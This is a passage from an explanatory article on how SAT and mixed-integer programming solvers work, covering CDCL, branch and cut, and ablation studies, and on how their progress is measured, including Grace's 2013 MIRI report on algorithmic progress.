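# Progress in SAT and integer-programming solvers, and what it suggests about returns to research

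## What are SAT and integer-programming solvers, and how is their progress measured?

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver finds the best plan within a set of linear limits when some of the plan's quantities must be whole numbers. Both search very large sets of combinations. Researchers have held competitions between SAT solvers since the early 1990s, and they can still run old and new versions of MIP solvers on the same problems, so they can measure how much both kinds of program have improved.

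SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability. Solvers read the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or", and every clause must hold. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

(a or b), (not a or not b), (not b or c), (not c or a)

Three variables allow eight assignments. Setting a to true and b to false satisfies all four clauses, whatever c is. Adding a fifth clause, (not a or b), makes the formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment works. Together with (a or b), the new clause forces b to be true. Then (not a or not b) forces a to be false, (not b or c) forces c to be true, and (not c or a) forces a to be true, which is a contradiction. A specific formula like this is called an instance. Real instances come from engineering. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) lists automated planning, test pattern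 generation and hardware verification as the first breakthrough applications.

For MIP, take a workshop that makes cabinets and benches. A cabinet needs 6 hours and 1 sheet of plywood and earns 5. A bench needs 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns 4. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. With x cabinets and y benches, the task is to

maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y whole and not negative.

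If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 cabinets and 1.5 benches, earning 21. Rounding down to 3 and 1 earns only 19, and rounding up to 3 and 2 needs 26 hours, which exceeds the limit. The best whole-number plan is 4 cabinets and no benches, earning 20, and rounding the fractional plan can't produce it. Only 13 whole-number plans fit the limits, so they can all be checked by hand. Without the whole-number requirement, the problem is a linear program (LP). A "mixed" model has some variables that must be whole, such as trucks, and others that need not be, such as litres of fuel. Companies use MIP solvers to route vehicles and passengers. *An Overview of Mathematical Programming Solvers* (HEP Journals, 2026) also lists planning and scheduling in manufacturing, energy and logistics.

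### Why both problems are hard

Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the clauses, but finding one that satisfies them all can take far longer. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments. For n = 100 that is about 10³⁰, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need about forty trillion years to try them all. Solvers prune the search by ruling out huge groups of assignments at once, and on many instances this leaves little to search. But for every known method there are formulas on which running time grows exponentially, roughly as cⁿ for some c above 1, so each extra variable multiplies the time by about c. Polynomial growth is much slower. If time grows as n³, for example, doubling n multiplies it by eight.

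NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such evidence. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which an editor's letter in *Communications of the ACM* (2014) ranks among the most outstanding open questions in computer science and mathematics.

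MIP is at least as hard as SAT. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the clause (a or not b) becomes the linear constraint a + (1 − b) ≥ 1, so a MIP solver can decide any SAT instance. By contrast, some methods solve every LP in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method has this guarantee, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of it has ever performed satisfactorily in practice, whereas the dual simplex algorithm lacks the guarantee and gave astonishing results. MIP has no such guarantee, yet *Operational Research* (2023) recounts that by the end of the 1990s researchers were routinely solving real MIPs with thousands of variables to proven optimality. Worst-case hardness describes the hardest instances of each size, which an airline or a chip designer may never encounter.

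### Six ways to score the same two programs

Because running time depends heavily on the instance, a fair comparison uses the same instances for the old and new programs and, to isolate the effect of the algorithms, the same machine. The speed-up on an instance is the old running time divided by the new one. The table below shows invented data for two solvers on five instances, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

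| Instance | Variables | Old solver | New solver | Speed-up | Faster of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 300 | 10 s | 1 s | 10 | 1 s |
| B | 5,000 | 5 s | 500 s | 0.01 | 5 s |
| C | 800 | 200 s | 2 s | 100 | 2 s |
| D | 1,200 | 900 s | 9 s | 100 | 9 s |
| E | 2,000 | no answer in 1,000 s | 10 s | more than 100 | 10 s |

Total running time on the four instances that both programs solve falls from 1,115 seconds to 512, so the new solver looks about 2.2 times as fast. Most of that total comes from the two or three slowest runs, so solver researchers usually prefer the geometric mean speed-up, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five speed-ups. With this measure, a tenfold gain on one instance cancels a tenfold loss on another. The geometric mean is 10 if E's speed-up is counted as exactly 100.

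But the speed-up on E is not exactly 100, because nobody knows how long the old solver would have needed. If it would have needed 100,000 seconds, the speed-up on E is 10,000 and the geometric mean rises to 25. Whenever the old solver times out and the new one finishes, the measured speed-up is only a lower bound, and it depends on the time limit. Cutting the limit to 600 seconds lowers the geometric mean to 8.3, though neither program has changed. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, point out this bias and an opposite one, in which discarding more instances as "too easy" raises the measured speed-up. They also describe an extreme case in which progress, measured as a speed-up, was infinite. In January 2008 researchers published an LP with 29 million variables that no program of the day could solve, and it was first solved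 in April 2009, after a run of 139 days.

Counting the instances solved within the limit avoids the problem of unknown times. By this count, the old solver scores 4 and the new one 5, a modest gain that does not reflect the hundredfold speed-ups on C and D. PAR-2 combines counting and timing by averaging the running times, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the limit. The old solver's PAR-2 is 623 seconds and the new solver's is 104, a sixfold improvement. The penalty for E makes up nearly two thirds of the old score.

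The yearly SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds, so an unsolved instance incurs a penalty of 10,000 points, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The choice of score can decide who wins a prize. Froleyks and colleagues report that in the 2020 main track, a solver that solved 248 instances took third place ahead of one that solved 250, because it was faster on many of the instances it solved.

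The last column of the table is the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that picks the fastest real solver for each instance. It averages 5.4 seconds, against 104 for the new solver, and almost all of the difference comes from B, where the old program is still far better. Such differences also occur in practice. In the same 2020 track, the best single solver handled 264 of 400 instances and the virtual best handled 316. Koch and colleagues compare the virtual best of around 2001 with that of 2020, arguing that a user with a hard problem would try every solver available. About ten years earlier, they and others tested the three main commercial MIP solvers and found that the averages were about equal, but on single instances the fastest could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. The drawback of the virtual best solver is that nobody can run it, because the fastest program for each instance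 isn't known in advance.

The last measure is the largest size solved. In the table it is 5,000 variables for both programs, so there is no progress by this measure. That is partly because B, a large instance, happens to suit the old solver, and variable counts are a poor guide to difficulty in general. But users often want to solve larger problems, and a large speed-up may add little to the size they can solve. Size records also need careful interpretation, because people use more computing time to set them as the years go by. The largest number factored without special tricks grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits by the early 2010s, while the computing time used for each record rose roughly ten-thousandfold from 1990 on.

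### Why AI researchers took an interest

The factoring figures come from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report that Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley concerned with the long-run consequences of AI. If AI systems one day do the research that improves AI systems, how quickly they improve will depend on how much improvement each round of algorithm research yields. MIRI's announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, gives this question, the economics of an "intelligence explosion", as the reason for collecting the data. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in between half a year and five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

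Solvers suit such a study because speed is well defined and the test instances do not change. Others in AI have used them for the same reason. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares gains in training neural networks with gains in MIP solvers, whose distinct commercial releases can be tested on fixed hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites studies of LP and SAT solvers as forerunners. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) charts SAT competition results as a measure of AI progress.

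Grace surveyed SAT, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mostly MIP) and machine learning, and judged the gains from algorithms to be roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

The SAT data came from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Organisers reuse some instances, and Grace found 189 industrial and handcrafted ones that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that some solver had solved. For each she took the fastest time of any entrant in each year, in effect a virtual best solver, and divided the later time by the earlier. The average ratio was 0.65, or 19 percent less time per year. Times fell 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011, though the organisers also changed machines before the 2011 competition. Times fell 24 percent a year on instances that had taken over 100 seconds,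 and 9 percent a year on those that had taken under a second. For randomly generated instances, the average annual fall was 12 percent at the easier end of each type and 29 percent at the harder end. The report's summary gives a range of 5 to 15 percent a year, which is below the 19 and 29 percent averages.

There are two reasons to think that even the higher figures are too low. Grace left timeouts out of the averages, so instances that went from unsolvable to solved were not counted. She also averaged ratios, which, as she acknowledges, gives great weight to any instance that happened to run quickly the first time. In the invented table, the average of new time over old time on instances A to D is 25, which suggests that the new solver is 25 times slower, but by the geometric mean over the same four instances it is 5.6 times faster.

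Hand-picked instances, by contrast, overstate progress. Grace also reproduced a list by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, who had chosen instances to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, on unknown hardware. Another, c6288, ran past the time limit in every year on the list.

For MIP, Grace relied on a lecture by Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. Bixby had compared CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real-world models, apparently on one machine, after removing many models as too easy and a few as too hard. Grace combined this comparison with some early Gurobi tests and one production-planning problem, and concluded that MIP algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year. SAT solvers improved much more slowly, taking 19 percent less time per year, which doubles their speed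 in a little over three years.

It also depends on the measure. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of those CPLEX versions, on what looks like the same collection of models, and found a geometric mean speed-up of 67.9, or a doubling every 2.6 years over sixteen years. Timeouts probably explain the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the models within the 30,000-second limit, so a direct comparison misses most of the gain. Multiplying together the speed-ups between neighbouring versions misses less of it.

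The headline comparison with hardware is based on chess, Go and physics simulation, and on a report by Bixby that algorithms had sped up one type of LP by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600. The SAT and CPLEX times can't support that comparison because both were meant to hold hardware roughly constant.

Grace called her work "a collection of first glances". The sample probably overstates algorithmic progress, because people notice fields that improve quickly. MIP in particular came to her attention because of its speed-ups. Easily measured qualities may also improve faster than the ones people care about. The most important limit for any argument about returns to research is that nearly all the data are on outputs. She had little data on how many people worked on these solvers, or for how long.

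The estimate is out of date, since its SAT data stop in 2011 and its MIP data in 2010. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the 50 to 100 percent figure "with low confidence" and noted that nobody had updated the points since 2013. Solvers have improved a good deal since then. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that MIP solvers have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, including gains from hardware.

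## How do the solvers work?

SAT and MIP solvers both split a problem into cases, and most of their speed comes from ruling out cases without checking them individually. A SAT solver does this by using logic to show that some combination of values breaks a clause, while a MIP solver mostly uses arithmetic to show that no plan in a whole group beats the best plan found so far.

### From DPLL to CDCL

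In the early 1960s Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed the DPLL procedure, named after their initials. The solver starts with a decision, which means it picks a variable and guesses its value. It then applies unit propagation. A literal is a variable or its negation, and when all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true. Setting it may leave another clause with only one literal that can still be true, in which case the process repeats. If every literal in a clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict. It then backtracks by undoing the latest decision and trying the opposite value. If both values of the first decision fail, the formula is unsatisfiable.

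Take eight variables, a to h, and six clauses:

1. (not a or d)
2. (not b or e)
3. (not c or f)
4. (not d or not f or g)
5. (not d or not f or h)
6. (not g or not h)

Suppose the solver guesses that a, b and c are true, in that order. Each guess starts a new level, and the values that follow from it belong to the same level.

| Level | Decision | Unit propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a is true | clause 1 makes d true |
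| 2 | b is true | clause 2 makes e true |
| 3 | c is true | clause 3 makes f true, clause 4 makes g true, clause 5 makes h true |

Now g and h are both true and clause 6 fails. DPLL would change c to false and keep everything from levels 1 and 2. But c led to the conflict only by making f true, and with c false, DPLL can still guess that f is true and reach the same conflict again.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) adds an analysis of the conflict. The solver starts from clause 6, which failed because g and h are true. Clause 5 forced h to be true because d and f were true, so the solver replaces h with d and f in the explanation. Clause 4 forced g to be true, also because of d and f, so the solver replaces g in the same way. Now the explanation contains only d and f, which together cause the conflict whatever values the other six variables have. The solver stops there because f is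 the only variable left from level 3. It then adds a seventh clause, (not d or not f), to the formula. Each replacement is a step of resolution, the rule that (X or h) and (Y or not h) together imply (X or Y).

The solver then backjumps. In the learned clause, d belongs to level 1 and f to level 3, so the solver returns to level 1. This undoes b as well as c, since b did not contribute to the conflict. With d still true, the learned clause makes f false, and clause 3 then makes c false. The solver guesses again that b is true, which makes e true. Setting g to false satisfies the remaining clauses, and h can take either value.

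Eight variables have 256 possible assignments, and the three decisions that failed cover 32 of them. The learned clause excludes the 64 assignments, a quarter of the total, in which d and f are both true. The clause follows from the original six, so none of the 64 was a solution, but with it the solver never has to visit them. Ganesh (2011), in lecture slides on solver design, notes that learned clauses in general block the assignment that failed and a large set of other bad ones. Longer clauses exclude fewer assignments. A clause with k literals excludes one in 2ᵏ, so a clause of 20 literals excludes only about one in a million.

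The saving grows quickly with the number of variables that are irrelevant to a conflict. Suppose a formula has no solution with a true, and the solver decides forty variables like b between a and c. DPLL may have to rediscover the clash between d and f for every combination of those forty values, up to about a trillion times, while CDCL needs to find it only once.

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah brought this kind of learning into SAT solving in 1996 with their solver GRASP. *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, 2011) is one of the few careful studies of a modern solver's components, and it also describes most of the techniques below.

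### What the other parts of a SAT solver save

Solvers spend most of their running time on unit propagation. The obvious method is to keep a counter for every clause, update it whenever one of the clause's literals gets a value, and reverse the update when the solver backtracks. A clause of a hundred literals can need many updates, nearly all of them useless, because the clause can't force its last literal to be true until the other 99 are false.

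In 2001, the solver Chaff replaced the counters with watched literals, which lead to the same deductions with less work. For each clause, the solver watches two literals that are not false. While neither is false, the clause can't force anything, and the solver ignores it. When one becomes false, the solver looks through the clause for another literal to watch, and if it finds none, the remaining watched literal must be true. Backtracking only removes values, so it never makes a watched literal false, and the solver doesn't need to update the watches.

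Chaff also introduced a new rule for choosing the next variable, called variable state independent decaying sum (VSIDS). Each variable (in Chaff itself, each literal) has an activity score that rises when it takes part in a conflict and fades with time, and the solver picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. This keeps the search near variables involved in recent conflicts, where another short learned clause is most likely to turn up. An older rule in GRASP, dynamic largest individual sum (DLIS), picked the literal that occurred most often in clauses not yet satisfied. That count changes with every assignment, so DLIS takes more computation to maintain, and it is also less focused on the variables causing conflicts.

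After VSIDS picks a variable, phase saving sets it to its most recent value. The solver RSat introduced this technique in 2007. In the example, the backjump erased the values of b and e, although nothing was wrong with them. When the solver next decides on b, phase saving restores its old value. If a formula has loosely connected parts, this keeps the solver from re-solving a part it has already finished.

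In 1998 Carla Gomes and colleagues showed that the running times of search procedures like these have heavy tails, meaning that on the same kind of problem, most runs may be short while a few take exponentially longer. A poor early decision can leave the solver searching a huge region that contains no solution. To escape such regions, the solver restarts after a certain number of conflicts. It discards all its decisions but keeps the learned clauses and activity scores, so each new attempt builds on the earlier ones. MiniSat restarts after 100 conflicts, then after another 100, then 200, 100, 100, 200, 400, and so on, so that most attempts are short and a few are long.

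Every learned clause is one more clause to store and propagate, so solvers delete many of them. Glucose, a solver from around 2010, deletes aggressively. It ranks clauses by how many different decision levels their literals come from, with fewer being better. A solver that has deleted the reason for a failure may search the same region again. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, point out that Glucose's deletions make the algorithm incomplete, meaning that it is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer. In practice, Glucose has been one of the most successful solvers of its generation.

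The remaining techniques rewrite the formula. Preprocessing does this before the search, for instance by dropping a clause that a shorter clause already implies, or by eliminating a variable and keeping only the consequences of the clauses it appeared in. It would solve the example above without any search. The variable a occurs only in negated form, so making it false satisfies clause 1 without making any other clause harder to satisfy. The variables b and c also occur only in negated form, so making them false satisfies clauses 2 and 3. With those clauses removed, d occurs only in negated form too, and making it false satisfies clauses 4 and 5. Making g false then satisfies clause 6.

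*The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces which winning solver introduced each technique. In 2005, SatELite introduced serious preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search begins. In 2009, PrecoSAT added inprocessing, which pauses the search now and then to simplify the formula again using what the solver has learned. A 2017 solver from the Maple family added vivification, which tests whether a clause still holds with some of its literals removed. In 2019, CaDiCaL added target phases, which steer the variables' values towards the largest conflict-free assignment found so far.

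### Removing one part of a SAT solver at a time

Katebi and colleagues ran an ablation study on MiniSat 2.2.0, disabling its main features one by one to find out which matter. They used 1,000 instances from twelve application areas, the largest with 2.27 million variables. They made ten versions of each instance by shuffling the order of its variables and clauses, so that a lucky ordering could not decide the result. Every configuration therefore had 10,000 runs, each limited to 1,000 seconds. The table shows how many runs ended with an answer, in total and for four of the areas.

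| Part missing | All (10,000) | Circuit testing (1,000) | Software verification (1,200) | Network configuration (100) | Term rewriting (500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9,068 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 87 | 420 |
| clause learning | 4,837 | 965 | 336 | 0 | 116 |
| VSIDS | 6,932 | 1,000 | 592 | 20 | 248 |
| watched literals | 8,409 | 1,000 | 937 | 60 | 346 |
| restarts | 8,653 | 1,000 | 754 | 74 | 446 |

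Clause learning matters most by far: without it, MiniSat loses almost half of the runs it could otherwise finish. Its importance varies greatly by application, from circuit testing, where it is hardly needed, to network configuration, where instances are practically unsolvable without it. Restarts let the solver finish 303 more satisfiable runs and 112 more unsatisfiable ones overall, but they hurt performance on the term-rewriting instances. The smaller refinements matter much less. For example, MiniSat still finished 8,918 runs with phase saving off.

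These numbers count finished runs, so they are a poor measure of speed. A change that makes every run three times as fast adds only the runs that would otherwise have taken between 1,000 and 3,000 seconds, which is one reason the gain from watched literals looks so small here. The "without clause learning" configuration also lacks backjumping, because MiniSat's backjumps depend on the learned clause. It still runs conflict analysis, because VSIDS needs that to update its scores, but discards the result.

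Without VSIDS, MiniSat fell back on the older DLIS rule and finished 6,932 runs. Oddly, it finished more, 7,325, with completely random branching. VSIDS therefore added 2,136 runs compared with DLIS and 1,743 compared with random branching. Katebi and colleagues had no explanation for why DLIS did worse than random branching overall, though it did solve 477 that random branching missed.

### Branch and cut on the workshop problem

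The cabinet workshop problem from the previous section is small enough to show every part of a MIP solver's main method. The task was to maximise 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, where x is the number of cabinets, y is the number of benches, and both are whole numbers.

The solver first solves the LP relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement. The best plan for the relaxation is 3 cabinets and 1.5 benches, which earns 21. Every whole-number plan is also allowed in the relaxation, so no whole-number plan can earn more than 21. The solver has this limit, called the bound, before it finds any usable plan.

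Nobody can sell half a bench, so the solver branches into two cases, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2. Each case is a node of the search tree and has its own LP. With y ≥ 2, the best plan is 2 cabinets and 2 benches, earning 18. Both numbers are whole, so this node needs no further work, and the plan becomes the incumbent, the best whole-number plan so far. With y ≤ 1, the LP gives 3⅓ cabinets and 1 bench, earning 20.67.

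At this point the best plan must earn between 18 and 20.67. The optimality gap is the difference between the bound and the incumbent, usually as a percentage of the incumbent, so here it is 2.67/18, or about 15 percent. A user who only wants a good plan can stop once the gap is below, say, 1 percent. Proving optimality can take far longer than finding the best plan, because the solver may find that plan early and then take hours to lower the bound to meet it.

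A cutting plane lowers the bound without a branch. Halving the first limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and adding the second, x + 2y ≤ 6, gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. In any whole-number plan, x + y is a whole number, so it can't exceed 4. The plan of 3⅓ cabinets and 1 bench violates this new limit. The solver adds x + y ≤ 4 to the open node and solves the LP again, which gives 4 cabinets and no benches, earning 20. This whole-number plan replaces the incumbent. No open node has a bound above 20, so the gap is zero and the solver has proved that 20 is the best possible.

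Without the cut, the solver would have reached the same proof by splitting again, into x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4, and solving five LPs in all. If it had added the cut at the start, it would have needed only two LPs and no branching. In 1958, Ralph Gomory published a systematic way to derive such cuts. Each cut makes the LPs larger, so solvers generate many candidates but keep only the useful ones.

In practice, search trees can have millions of nodes, each with its own LP. Solving them all is feasible because a child's LP differs from its parent's by only a single bound or a few cuts. The dual simplex algorithm can therefore start from the parent's solution and usually needs only a few steps to correct it.

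### Presolve, branching rules and heuristics

Before solving the first LP, a MIP solver presolves the model, removing redundant constraints and tightening loose ones. If the workshop also had storage for ten pieces of furniture, presolve would drop the storage limit because the other limits allow at most 4 cabinets and 3 benches. The lecture slides *Presolve and Cutting Planes* (2009) describe presolve and cuts as two forms of one idea, since both leave the whole-number solutions unchanged and shrink the set of fractional ones. Presolve turns the original model into a new one, and the solver then adds cuts to the new model.

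Some presolve steps, called dual reductions, may remove feasible solutions, even optimal ones, as long as at least one optimal solution remains. Another step, probing, is closer to what SAT solvers do. It tentatively sets a yes-or-no variable to 0 and then to 1, and propagates the consequences through the constraints. If one value leads to a contradiction, the variable must have the other. Presolve also checks whether the model splits into independent blocks. Splitting 100 yes-or-no variables into two blocks of 50 reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰ per block.

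During the search, the solver must choose which fractional variable to branch on. A simple rule takes the one nearest to a half. Strong branching solves the LPs on both sides of each candidate branch and picks the variable that moves the bound most. With 30 candidates, this can require 60 extra LPs at one node, but the trees are much smaller. Pseudocost branching needs less computation because it predicts each variable's effect from its average effect in earlier branches. It works badly at the top of the tree, where there are no earlier branches and a poor choice does the most damage. Reliability branching, as Huang, Xiao and colleagues describe it in *An Overview of Mathematical Programming Solvers*, therefore uses strong branching until a variable has a long enough record, then predicts its effect from that record.

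Primal heuristics search for good plans but aren't guaranteed to find them. Starting heuristics look for a first whole-number plan, for example by fixing variables one at a time and propagating the effects. Improvement heuristics search near plans that the solver already has. One of these, RINS, fixes every variable that has the same value in the incumbent and the LP solution, then solves the much smaller MIP that remains. A better incumbent lets the solver discard every node whose bound falls short of it. In the workshop example, if a heuristic had found the plan worth 20 at the outset, the solver would only have had to prove that no other plan was better.

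### Removing one part of a MIP solver at a time

In *Facets of Combinatorial Optimization* (2013), edited by Jünger and Reinelt, Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling reported tests of CPLEX 12.5 with components turned off and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. Of 3,002 models, CPLEX could solve 471 within the limit only with presolve and 9 only without it. On models that took more than ten seconds, turning presolve off increased running times by a factor of more than 11 on average. An earlier test by Robert Bixby and Edward Rothberg similarly found a factor of about ten for presolve, and a larger one only for cutting planes.

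Achterberg and Wunderling also counted nodes. Dividing the change in time by the change in nodes gives a rough estimate of how the time per node changed, shown in the last column below. The figures are averages for models that took more than ten seconds.

| Part missing | Running time | Nodes | Time per node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| primal presolve reductions | × 6.06 | × 5.26 | × 1.15 |
| primal heuristics | × 1.95 | × 3.56 | × 0.55 |
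| dual presolve reductions | × 1.77 | × 1.93 | × 0.92 |
| probing | × 1.56 | × 2.02 | × 0.77 |
| presolve at later nodes | × 1.24 | × 1.33 | × 0.93 |
| symmetry detection | × 1.23 | × 1.30 | × 0.95 |
| conflict analysis | × 1.13 | × 1.18 | × 0.96 |
| repeating presolve at the root | × 1.10 | × 0.95 | × 1.16 |

Primal reductions, which simplify the model without losing any legal solution, dominate the list. Heuristics cut the number of nodes by a factor of 3.56 but the time by a factor of only 1.95, partly because they take time to run. They are meant to find legal solutions quickly, which these averages don't show. With heuristics turned off, CPLEX took 5.4 times as long to find its first legal solution. It also could no longer solve 146 models within the time limit, though it solved 15 that it could not solve with heuristics on.

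Conflict analysis helps CPLEX less than experience with SAT would suggest. It is a version of clause learning, which is essential to MiniSat, but in CPLEX it improves performance by 13 percent and lets the solver solve only a handful of additional models. A likely reason is that a MIP solver already discards most of its nodes by comparing bounds, which leaves fewer for learning to eliminate.

### Why the contributions do not add up

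Multiplying such factors together, or ranking techniques by them to measure their share of progress, works only if each technique has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Suppose two techniques are useless alone but together make a solver ten times as fast. Removing either one loses the whole factor of ten, so each gets credit for ten, and their product is a hundred. If instead either technique alone gives the full factor of ten and the second adds nothing, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero in an ablation.

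Both patterns occur in real solvers. Koch and colleagues note that one presolve step may remove variables and so let another remove more, and that when one component is turned off, the others often make up part of the loss. In CPLEX, much of the value of the starting heuristics comes from giving the improvement heuristics a plan to improve. CPLEX also has a group of quick heuristics that run before the first LP. Removing them makes the first plan come much later but raises total time by only 7 percent, because other heuristics find equally good plans later. Cutting planes interact in such complicated ways that Bixby and Rothberg also tested removing one type at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type in the test, caused the greatest loss.

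An ablation also removes a technique from a modern solver whose developers have tuned its parts to work together. The resulting loss in performance may be quite different from what the technique added when it was first introduced.

### Cheaper steps and fewer steps

A solver's running time is the number of steps it takes multiplied by the average time per step. In SAT, a step is roughly one decision or conflict along with its propagation, and in MIP it is one node. Techniques that shorten each step have much the same effect as a faster computer. Techniques that reduce the number of steps are less predictable, because they may do nothing on one instance and remove almost the entire search on another. Most techniques mainly improve one of the two factors, and many make the other somewhat worse.

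| Technique | Main effect | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAT: clause learning and backjumping | fewer steps | more clauses to propagate |
| SAT: watched literals | cheaper steps | almost none |
| SAT: VSIDS | fewer steps, each cheaper than with DLIS | almost none |
| SAT: restarts | fewer steps | some decisions made twice |
| SAT: deletion of learned clauses | cheaper steps | some clauses learned twice |
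| SAT: preprocessing and inprocessing | both | time outside the search |
| MIP: dual simplex from the parent's solution | cheaper steps | almost none |
| MIP: cutting planes | fewer steps | larger LPs |
| MIP: presolve | both | time before the search |
| MIP: strong branching | fewer steps | extra LPs at each node |
| MIP: primal heuristics | fewer steps | time on attempts that fail |

Better engineering alone can make a solver much faster on some instances. CPLEX has a routine that finds yes-or-no variables which must always be equal. Achterberg and Wunderling rewrote it so that its running time no longer grows with the square of the size of certain groups of variables. The search takes the same path as before, and the average gain is only 2 percent. But the time for one airline model fell from 151.5 seconds to 4.2, and on a model for scheduling public-transport staff, the time for the routine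 itself fell from 3,543 seconds to 0.4.

The largest speed-ups, though, seem to come from taking fewer steps. Koch and colleagues list node counts and times for a few instances, comparing solvers from around 2001 on a Pentium III with solvers from around 2020 on a modern desktop machine. They estimate that the hardware alone accounts for a factor of about 20. On the instance bell5, the time fell from 411 seconds to 0.03, a speed-up of 13,700. The number of nodes fell from 687,056 to 915, a factor of 750, leaving a factor of 18, about what the new machine would give by itself. On the instance air05, however, the new solver needed slightly more nodes than the old one (2,189 against 1,961) and was still 209 times as fast. After allowing for the hardware, each node took about a twelfth as long, perhaps partly because the new solvers can use eight processor cores at once.

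The most extreme case in their list is neos1171737. The old solver needed 28,354 nodes and more than 32 hours, an average of about four seconds per node. The new solver finished at the root node in 2.67 seconds on a machine 20 times as fast, so that one node took roughly 13 times as much computation as an average node in the old solver's run.

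## How much faster have SAT solvers become?

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran past competition winners on the same machines and instances. By their count, the 2022 winner solves twice as many instances as the MiniSat of 2005. Converting that gain into a speed-up takes further assumptions. The researchers set out to refute João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who built GRASP and have both argued that SAT solving has seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades.

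### Thirty years of solvers on the same machines

Biere and colleagues began collecting old solvers in 2019. Most links to the oldest solvers' code no longer worked, so some of the original programmers searched their old computers for it. For three solvers, including BerkMin and siege from 2003, only the compiled program survives. The team wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches for the others. Some old solvers silently cut off long clauses and so worked on a different formula, and zChaff gave wrong answers on 64-bit machines. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on any instance in the original six benchmark sets.

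In an extended version of the study, Biere and colleagues ran 34 solvers on the 2,400 main-track instances from seven competitions. Each solver had 5,000 seconds and up to 127 GB of memory per instance, on processors from 2016. The table shows how many instances some of the solvers solved. The last column also includes the 2020 and 2021 sets.

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2019 set (400) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | All seven (2,400) |
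| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boehm1, 1992 | 2 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 51 | 184 |
| GRASP, 1997 | 3 | 35 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 94 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 103 | 32 | 47 | 87 | 376 |
| BerkMin, 2003 | 48 | 125 | 48 | 77 | 62 | 476 |
| MiniSat, 2005 | 61 | 153 | 133 | 135 | 110 | 821 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 178 | 190 | 141 | 1,065 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 75 | 212 | 187 | 191 | 165 | 1,154 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 74 | 203 | 187 | 205 | 176 | 1,203 |
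| Maple, 2016 | 74 | 217 | 217 | 237 | 181 | 1,333 |
| Maple, 2019 | 80 | 235 | 234 | 245 | 203 | 1,447 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 80 | 242 | 258 | 276 | 220 | 1,600 |
| Kissat, 2022 | 80 | 249 | 256 | 281 | 232 | 1,665 |
| CaDiCaL, 2023 | 79 | 235 | 247 | 272 | 285 | 1,646 |

Newer solvers do better on every set, with a few exceptions. The oddest is GRASP, which solves only half as many instances as Boehm1, the 1992 winner, even though GRASP has clause learning and Boehm1 doesn't. Boehm1 was also the only one of the 34 solvers to solve two of the 2021 instances. GRASP's slow rule for choosing variables may partly explain its poor result. Chaff, which combined clause learning with watched literals and VSIDS, solves four times as many instances as GRASP. Clause learning seems to have needed those faster methods to be effective.

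### Where the large steps fall

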